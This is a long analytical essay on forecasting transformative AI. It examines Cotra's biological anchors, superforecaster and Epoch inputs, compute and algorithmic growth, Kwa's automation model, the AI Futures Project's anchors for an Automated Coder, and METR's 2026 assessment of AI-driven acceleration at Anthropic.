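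Her spending projection starts at $1 billion for the largest training run of 2025. She guessed that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train TAI. The largest technology companies already held tens of billions in cash, some of them over $100 billion, and could borrow against their market value. Since salaries, data and smaller experiments would use part of the budget, she estimated that the final training run would cost $100 billion. At that rate, spending on the largest run doubles every 2.3 years.

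Spending eventually reaches her ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow 3% a year. She based the 1% on past megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's US output, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

These inputs give a rough figure for what a developer could buy in 2050. After ten halvings of the price, a dollar buys 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP. The US economy was worth about $21 trillion in 2020. Thirty years of 3% growth would bring it to $51 trillion, so the ceiling on spending would be $510 billion:

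4.1 × 10^20 × 5.1 × 10^11 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP

Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every 2 to 3.5 years. After 25 years of such progress, 2 × 10^32 FLOP would achieve as much as 3 × 10^34 to 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2025. Her model gave an 8% chance that developers could afford the required compute by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

The range is this wide because spending growth has slowed to 3% a year by 2050. Together with cheaper chips and better algorithms, that brings total growth to between 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold a year. Each extra factor of ten in the requirement therefore delays the date by about four years, and the anchors differ by many factors of ten.

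In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of the training compute required. She had come to think that an AI able to automate most AI research would be transformative enough, since it could speed up the development of everything else, and that short training examples might be enough to produce one. A dollar also bought 6 to 14 times as much computation as she had assumed, because newer chips did two to three times as much per dollar as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of her rental price, and developers were using about half of their chips' capacity, up from a third. However, she now thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was less likely.

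### Whether brains are any guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the method. He objected that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is no guide to the amount an AI needs. He also expected researchers to find new techniques that no steady rate of algorithmic improvement could represent. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could by 1920.

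In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped popularise the forecast, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. He still values the method because he uses it to set limits on when TAI might arrive, and does not expect it to give an exact date. In an earlier summary on his blog, Cold Takes, he wrote that he found it the most informative forecast available, though its many assumptions made it less reliable.

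Yudkowsky seems right that the training compute needed for TAI can't be worked out from the brain's computation alone. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 500 times as much computation to train as a brain performs in 30 years, and it did not bring about TAI. Cotra had allowed for a gap like this by raising the lifetime anchor 10,000-fold, but that multiplier was her own judgement. A multiplier of 100 or a million would have given a very different requirement from the same facts about the brain.

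Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm, but Astral Codex Ten finds that, as of early 2026, AI had improved mostly through more computation and steady refinement of existing methods, as Cotra assumed. His conclusion that her date was too late has held up better. He had argued that if existing methods were not going to work until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first, but the existing methods worked sooner than that.

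Karnofsky's reply works only if the anchors set limits, and the upper limit is weaker than it looks. On Cotra's assumptions, 1% of the largest economy's output in 2100 would be about $2.2 trillion, which would buy 2.2 × 10^36 FLOP at her maximum of 10^24 FLOP per dollar. The evolution anchor is about 45,000 times larger. Better algorithms could close the gap, but the limit would then depend on a forecast of algorithmic progress as well as on biology. The limit also assumes that developers with as much computation as evolution used would know what to do with it.

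The blogger nostalgebraist made a different criticism, that Cotra's whole model amounted to the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. Given enough decades of falling prices, almost any amount of computation becomes affordable. Astral Codex Ten replies that the model is still useful because it calculates when that will happen. It agrees with nostalgebraist's side remark that Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress largely on one paper about image recognition, and identifies this as the largest error in her model.

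A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that the framework is more neutral than it looks. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for instance, can set the compute requirement very high and let it fall as fast as data collection improves. That is true, but the assumption about data would then determine the forecast date, and compute would no longer be the driver in any useful sense.

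These criticisms give little reason to stop using compute as an input. They mostly concern the compute requirement, which was always the weaker half of the forecast. But the growth projections were also open to dispute, and a 2022 forecasting tournament produced an alternative set.

### What superforecasters changed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Just over 30 of them answered each of three questions that resemble inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar put their median answers into it. The last column of the table adds later data.

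| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 for 2025, raised to 3.8 × 10^18 in 2022 | 7 × 10^17 for 2024 | Above all three by 2023 |
| Halving time of the price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion for 2025 | $35 million for 2024 | Hundreds of millions by mid-2026 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years from 2025 | 8.4 years | 7 months since 2020 |
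| Halving time of the requirement through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 9 months |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model's median moves from 2050 to about 2090. The chance that developers can afford the required compute by 2050 falls from 46% to 20%. Across the superforecasters' range, the median runs from about 2065 at the most aggressive end to after 2100 at the most conservative.

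Hadshar finds that growth in spending caused more of the difference than any other input. As a rough calculation, if the superforecasters' 2024 figures grow at their rates until 2050, a dollar buys about 5.7 × 10^19 FLOP and the largest run costs about $300 million, which gives 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Cotra's inputs give 2 × 10^32 FLOP, about 12,000 times as much. Chip prices account for a factor of 7 and spending for a factor of 1,700. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, which offsets some of this, but they were answering a narrower question, about image recognition.

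Cotra had worked backwards from what a company might pay for TAI. Many superforecasters started from what training runs cost at the time and multiplied that by a modest factor. In notes quoted by Hadshar, their teams cited costs that seemed stuck around $10 million, technology companies cutting their budgets, and a shortage of text to train on. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty price data, so some of the future chips they predicted were worse than chips already on sale.

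The superforecasters' median forecast implied that the most expensive training run would not cost hundreds of millions of dollars until around 2050. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates and finds that the most expensive known run had already cost that much by July 2026.

Cotra's 2020 forecast put spending on the largest training run of 2025 at $1 billion, which was too high. Combined with her forecast of compute prices, that spending implied a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the actual figure of about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Developers spent less than she expected, but each dollar bought more compute, so the two errors largely offset each other.

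The same superforecasters also underestimated what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* looked at four results, three on AI benchmarks and one at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. Across all the questions resolved so far, not just those about AI, neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That rule would have predicted spending on training runs much better than the superforecasters did.

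Participants in the tournament also gave direct forecasts of TAI, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The median superforecaster gave this a 3.75% chance by 2070, whereas Cotra's model gives about 35% with the superforecasters' inputs. They expected compute to grow much more slowly than Cotra did, but that explains only part of their scepticism. They probably also rejected her estimate of the compute required, or doubted that TAI would follow once developers could afford that much.

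### The same swap in Epoch's Direct Approach

The comparison does not depend much on Cotra's anchors. In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, a model that estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws rather than biology. The requirement is, roughly, the training compute a language model would need before its work could pass for a human's over long stretches. With Epoch AI's default inputs, the median date for TAI was 2036. Hadshar also reran this model with the tournament's answers, and the median became 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and 2052 with the experts'.

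Spending growth was again the largest cause of the difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's range for spending growth was 34% to 91% a year, and the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%. Poleg's chart shows the record cost rising roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and mid-2026, or about 100% a year, so even Epoch AI's range was slightly too low for that period.

Replacing the growth inputs delayed the forecast date by 29 years in one model and 40 in the other, although the two models set the compute requirement in completely different ways. Disagreement about company budgets affected the date as much as many disputes about the nature of intelligence do.

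### The largest training run today

Grok 4 is still the largest training run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The record could well be higher by now, because developers often do not disclose how much compute they use. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so the record grew about 1,700-fold in five years, or 4.4-fold a year. That fits Epoch AI's estimated trend of fivefold a year for leading language models (90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold).

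The cost of training these models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year. Together, these rates imply that training compute has grown about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49), mostly because of higher spending. In Poleg's chart, however, the record training cost has only doubled each year since GPT-4. Either the cost of the largest runs is growing more slowly, or the most expensive runs are secret.

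### Compute that the largest run leaves out

The largest training run is convenient to count, but it accounts for a shrinking share of the computing AI developers do. Denain and Wu describe the final training run as the last step of a long search, after experiments at various sizes, the production of synthetic training data, and the training of whole models that the company never releases. Their article for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, draws on figures that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they listed on the stock market.

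If final training runs always used a third of research compute, counting the total instead would triple the figure, but at fivefold annual growth this would shift the forecast date by only about eight months. The date would shift more if the share were changing. If the share fell from a half to a tenth over five years, total research compute would grow five times as much as the largest run did, so its annual growth factor would be about 1.4 times as high.

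Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did, makes it harder to separate training from inference (running a trained model). Reinforcement learning counts as training, but the model produces its attempts in the same way as it answers a customer. Models released since late 2024 also often do better when they reason for longer, which uses more compute for inference. This is one reason the Epoch Capabilities Index could start rising faster in 2024 without a matching jump in training compute.

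Davidson's count of trials is a poor measure of progress made without larger training runs, because it rises only when a run sets a new record for training compute. If no run has used more compute than Grok 4, the count has not risen since July 2025, even though AI systems have gained new capabilities since then. A count of all research compute would have kept rising.

The better measures are becoming available. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* announced estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. The broader totals still mostly describe the supply of chips, and Epoch AI points out that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity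 grew 2.6-fold.

At current rates, a 1,000-fold increase takes 4.3 years for training compute, 4.5 years for agent capacity and 7.5 years for the computing power of chips sold, which grows 2.5-fold a year. The right metric depends on what the requirement refers to. The lifetime anchor describes how one mind learns, so a single training run is a fair comparison. Evolution also produced an enormous number of designs that failed, so its closest counterpart is all the compute that developers use for research, including research that fails. A forecaster interested in TAI also needs to know how many copies of a system the world can run, because even a highly capable model would not transform an economy if there were too few chips to run it.

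### Davidson's calculation with actual growth

Davidson had to guess how much compute would grow after 2020. The results below use his formula with Epoch AI's figures for the growth that took place, so they are not his own estimates.

He counted 17.7 orders of magnitude of growth from 1956 to GPT-3. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew by another 3.2, almost as much as his conservative case allowed for the whole period to 2036. The total of 20.9 is 69.4 doublings. At five doublings of compute to one of researcher-years, and 16.5 years for each of those, this comes to

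69.4 / 5 × 16.5 = 229 failed trials,

compared with 194 in 2020.

The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 then depends on growth over the next ten years. In the lowest case, spending on the largest run stays flat and only the 49% annual improvement in chips adds compute. In the middle case, spending also rises from an assumed $500 million to $100 billion, the figure in Davidson's aggressive case. In the highest case, compute keeps growing fivefold a year. For the middle case, growth of 4.0 orders of magnitude counts as 44 trials, and with a first-trial probability of 1/300 the formula gives

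44 / (300 + 229 + 44 − 1) = 44/572 = 7.7%.

The last column applies the same growth to Davidson's evolutionary anchor, which spans 20 orders of magnitude starting at 10^21 FLOP. Grok 4's training compute was 5.7 orders of magnitude above that starting point.

| Growth from 2027 to 2036 | Orders of magnitude | New trials | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance with the evolutionary anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
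| Cheaper chips only | 1.7 | 19 | 3% | 6% |
| Largest run reaches $100 billion | 4.0 | 44 | 8% | 14% |
| Fivefold a year | 7.0 | 77 | 13% | 21% |

The highest case is almost certainly unaffordable. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $500 million to $140 trillion by 2036, more than the world economy produces in a year.

With the same $100 billion ceiling, Davidson's formula gave 12% in 2020 and gives 8% now. The forecast fell because the record growth in training compute since then did not produce AGI and used up much of the growth that was still affordable. If someone has secretly trained a system with ten times Grok 4's compute, at ten times the cost, the figure drops to 6%.

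A forecaster using Cotra's method would draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. She treats the requirement as fixed, so a larger training run means that developers are closer to meeting it, and faster growth makes the forecast date earlier. Davidson's isolated observer does not know the requirement, so each larger run without AGI is also evidence that the requirement is higher.

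## Effective compute and the level a milestone requires

AI systems can improve without larger training runs, so forecasters often project effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. They also need to estimate how much of it a milestone requires. Newer forecasting models base this estimate on how much AI already helps programmers or earns from customers, rather than on comparisons with the brain, as earlier models did.

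### A multiplier that depends on the test

Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^26 FLOP and its successor, a year later, with 5 × 10^26. During that year, researchers find algorithms that reach the same test score with 40% of the compute. The algorithmic multiplier is 1/0.4, or 2.5, so the successor has 12.5 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute relative to the older algorithms.

A different test could give a different multiplier. The new algorithms might need a tenth of the old compute to reach a given score in mathematics, but half of it in general knowledge. The multiplier would then be 10 or 2, and the model's effective compute would differ fivefold depending on which test the forecaster uses. At 12.5-fold growth a year, a fivefold increase takes about eight months. If no amount of compute would have let the old algorithms reach the score, the multiplier has no finite value.

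A forecaster therefore has to pick a measure of capability before effective compute means anything. The AI Futures Project uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI builds the index with a statistical model that estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare systems that took different tests. In its August 2026 model, the AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. It put the best AI's score at 161 points and rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, if effective compute grew 12.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase would add about 14 points. The forecasters themselves write that treating training compute as one number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught".

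Whether progress has sped up also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, and the fourth did not.

### How fast algorithms improve

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Thomas Kwa's February 2026 research note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, assumes a fivefold gain each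 year, near the top of this range. Kwa says such estimates are still highly uncertain.

Suppose a milestone needs a million times today's effective compute, and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Developers reach the milestone in 6.3 years if algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year, and in 4.3 years if they improve fivefold. The difference is only two years because training compute supplies much of the growth in effective compute in both cases.

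*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published by Hans Gundlach and colleagues in late 2025, found that much of the gain from better algorithms depends on how much compute is used. Earlier work had implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested the main innovations of that period in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Including other innovations from the research literature brought the total to under 100-fold. Much of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Allowing for this, the team could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold.

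The gain from a new algorithm can depend on scale. For example, an algorithm might be no better than the old one at 10^16 FLOP, but have an advantage that triples with every hundredfold increase in compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the old algorithm would need 81 times as much compute to match it. A small laboratory would therefore see much less progress from the new algorithm than a large one.

It is risky to project compute and algorithms as if they were independent. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress happened only because developers were training larger models, and that part would slow down if growth in training compute did.

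### From effective compute to automated research

Better algorithms also come from research, and AI now does some of that research. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework includes this feedback. If effective compute grew 12.5-fold a year, developers would cross the framework's 10,000-fold gap before AGI in about 3.6 years, even without AI's help.

Kwa's model keeps the feedback but has only eight parameters. It consists of two equations:

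S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(CS) − ln E))

In the first equation, S is the algorithmic multiplier and S′ is the rate at which it rises. C is compute, so CS is effective compute. L is human labour, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each of the others. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute add to research output, while β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

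The second equation calculates automation from effective compute. E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so automation gets ever closer to 100% without reaching it. The parameter v sets the curve's steepness. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute.

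Kwa gave each parameter a range and ran many simulations. The median date for automating 99% of AI research was in 2032. Two parameters, v and β, move that date the most.

In Kwa's model, compute at first grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. The table shows roughly how v affects the results across his range for 1/v. It assumes that this growth rate holds and that AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, the middle of his range for that date.

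| 1/v | Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 times as much | December 2028 |
| 2.85 | 17 times as much | September 2031 |
| 4.2 | 67 times as much | May 2034 |

Kwa's own dates differ somewhat because his compute growth slows after 2029 and his algorithms do not improve at a constant rate.

The higher β is, the more research it takes to keep algorithms improving at the same rate. Once algorithms are 1,000 times as efficient as now, research output has to be 8 times today's level if β is 0.3, the bottom of Kwa's range, and 1,000 times today's level if β is 1, the top.

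The forecast date depends little on how much research relies on labour rather than compute. Automation multiplies labour and compute grows quickly anyway, so progress is fast either way. But extra labour alone has a limited effect. With α at 0.2, near the middle of the range, 99% automation puts 100 times as much labour on each remaining task but raises research output only 2.5-fold.

Kwa made several assumptions he considers conservative, such as ruling out full automation. He concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Within his model, a later date does require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. But he calls his parameter values educated guesses, based on other timelines models and on asking around, and he doubts that anyone can test the model on past data because AI automated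 so little research before 2025. That seems like too little evidence for a claim about every reasonable model.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

Kwa's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. One milestone the AI Futures Model forecasts is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The model projects the growth of effective compute, with research speeding up as AI takes over more of the work, to estimate when effective compute reaches the level that an Automated Coder requires.

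The forecasters originally set that level using time horizons. In August 2026 they added two more anchors, coding uplift and AI company revenue, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Each of the three forecasters weighs the anchors, combines the results and adjusts the outcome using their own judgement.

### The time-horizon anchor

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* cut its estimate of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about seven months. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

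The required horizon remains a guess, and Lifland and colleagues are unsure whether any finite horizon is enough. They also point to strong disagreement over whether the doublings will get faster. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/0.1 = 40 months, whereas it always stays finite if every doubling takes four months. Kwa reports that changing this one parameter could move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049.

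The estimated time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. It estimates that the horizon is two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies than on METR's. The estimated horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the companies' tasks, a difference of about two years of progress at the current doubling time.

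### The coding-uplift anchor

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The forecasters give this anchor the most weight. In its simplest form, they assume that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

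log₂(19) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table shows what happens with other inputs.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Uplift required | Time needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
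| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 23 months | July 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. This is an advantage over time horizons, where the required level is much harder to pin down. The date depends more on the starting uplift. METR measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but thinks this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey.

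Those surveys are also the main evidence for the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues raise this estimate to 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend. They accept that staff probably exaggerate the uplift, but argue that this distorts the doubling time only if the exaggeration is growing.

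That isn't a good answer because the surveys differ. The 1.25 is the median answer from a group chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean. There are also wider doubts about staff surveys. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and wording, and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

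Records of code written avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

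Kwa's February model gives another way to check the doubling time. If AI does its share of the tasks almost instantly, people's speed depends only on the tasks left to them, and uplift is 1/(1 − f). It follows that

uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f) = (CS / E)^v.

If effective compute grows at a steady rate, uplift minus one grows exponentially, as Lifland and colleagues assume. At 13-fold growth a year, Kwa's range for v gives doubling times from 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end. A doubling time of about nine months, the middle of the range, would move his date from May 2028 to November 2029.

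Another objection, from a commenter on the August update, is that however much AI speeds engineers up, the speedup does not show that AI can work without them. In Kwa's model, an uplift of 20 means that AI can do 95% of the tasks. A company that dismissed its engineers at that point would have nobody to do the other 5%. The AI Futures Model allows for full automation by using a curve that levels off above 100%, at 105% by default, so AI eventually takes over every coding task. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary. The objection is fair against the simple extrapolation, since the last few tasks could take much longer to automate than the trend in uplift implies.

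### The revenue anchor

For the third anchor, the AI Futures Project fits the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer to ECI. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI. Since ECI has been rising by 15 points a year, simply extending this relationship would have revenue growing tenfold a year, the rate Anthropic has sustained for several years.

The forecasters expect growth to slow soon and assume that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year. At that growth rate, if ECI keeps rising at the same pace, each tenfold rise in revenue corresponds to a gain of 18 to 21 ECI points instead of 15. If an Automated Coder corresponded to 100 times today's revenue, revenue would reach that level in two years at tenfold annual growth, 2.4 years at sevenfold and 2.9 years at fivefold.

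Fitting revenue to ECI is better than extrapolating it by date, because the forecast then changes if data centre construction slows or AI speeds up research. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, and the fit includes neither. Forecasters must also guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in. A company could even reach the milestone with an unreleased model that earns nothing directly.

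Changes in market share can also make combined revenue growth accelerate when no single company's growth has. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the combined growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If two companies start with equal revenue and one grows 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, their total grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, although neither has sped up. A series that tracks the leading developer can jump similarly when another developer takes the lead.

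### Why the three anchors agree

Lifland and colleagues were surprised that the three anchors gave similar dates. The table shows their final forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026, which assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
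| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The long tails come partly from adjustments made outside the model. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown errors in the model and for shortages of training data. The model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these estimates were too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%.

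Kokotajlo made very little adjustment. The agreement between the anchors gives him some confidence, because he guessed the parameters without first working out what dates they implied. The forecasters mostly tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift parameters.

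Even if the guesses were unbiased, the anchors would share many errors. They use the same projections of compute and algorithmic progress, and under each anchor the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches some level. If effective compute grows more slowly than expected, all three dates move later and still agree.

Agreement among the three anchors is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose each anchor's date is typically wrong by a year. The average of the three is then typically wrong by seven months if the errors are independent, but by 11 months if they have a correlation of 0.8. The real correlation is unknown, but it is probably high because the anchors share one compute projection and one small group of guessers.

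As a further check, Kokotajlo compares events with *AI 2027*, the scenario his group published in April 2025. The group estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. In the scenario, an Automated Coder arrives 1.75 years after publication. At 75% speed, it would arrive after 1.75/0.75, or 2.3 years, which gives mid-2027. At 60% speed, it would arrive in early 2028. However, these speeds average several measures. Uplift, the measure the forecasters trust most for this purpose, was much further behind the scenario than the others, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario.

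### A longer forecast from the same quantities

Ege Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines, published by Epoch AI, also relies on revenue, but it assumes that growth slows by around 30% each time revenue doubles. If revenue initially grows sixfold a year, the middle of the AI Futures range, a hundredfold increase takes 2.6 years at a constant rate and roughly a decade with Erdil's slowdown. The disagreement is about how quickly growth will slow, which nobody can determine from the trend so far. Todd's figures are evidence against Erdil's slowdown for now, since combined revenue growth has risen, although the change in market shares explains much of the rise.

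Someone sceptical of short timelines could also use uplift to get a later date. They could assume that uplift in August 2026 was only 1.2 and that algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues. If they also use the slow end of Kwa's range for v and his 2.6-fold growth in compute, uplift minus one doubles every 18 months and uplift reaches 20 in 2036, eight years later than in Kokotajlo's version. Each of these numbers has some support, but an uplift of 1.2 is hard to reconcile with Kwa's calculation from merged code, and harder still with what METR found at Anthropic in the autumn.

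### The November revision

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic with access to internal data and unreleased models. They estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

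If ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the rate at which ECI rises halves the doubling time of uplift minus one. The middle of Kwa's range would then fall from about nine months to under five, close to Kokotajlo's guess.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. So although the anchors agreed in August, the model was not reliable even three months ahead.

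All of the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from keeping only the AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and the latest comes from extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

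The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's findings. His earlier post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could reflect a single jump in capability rather than a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

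Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a survey, staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. METR also warned that its measure of capability favours tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement.

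The measure is Anthropic's own version of ECI, and the result depends on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the first figure gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which matches the AI Futures estimate. The second gives about 1.3, which is at the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year. If the speed-up was only 1.3, little about the autumn was surprising, and the forecasts for 2027 lose much of the support from their most important evidence.

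## What happens to the date if compute growth slows

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but nobody knows how long that can last. A slowdown would push back the dates in a forecast that extrapolates AI capability from compute, but wouldn't change a forecast that extrapolates from calendar date. Whitfill and colleagues estimated this delay for METR's time horizon.

### What the trend by date predicts

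METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, times them, and fits a curve for each AI that relates its chance of success to the time people took. An AI's horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

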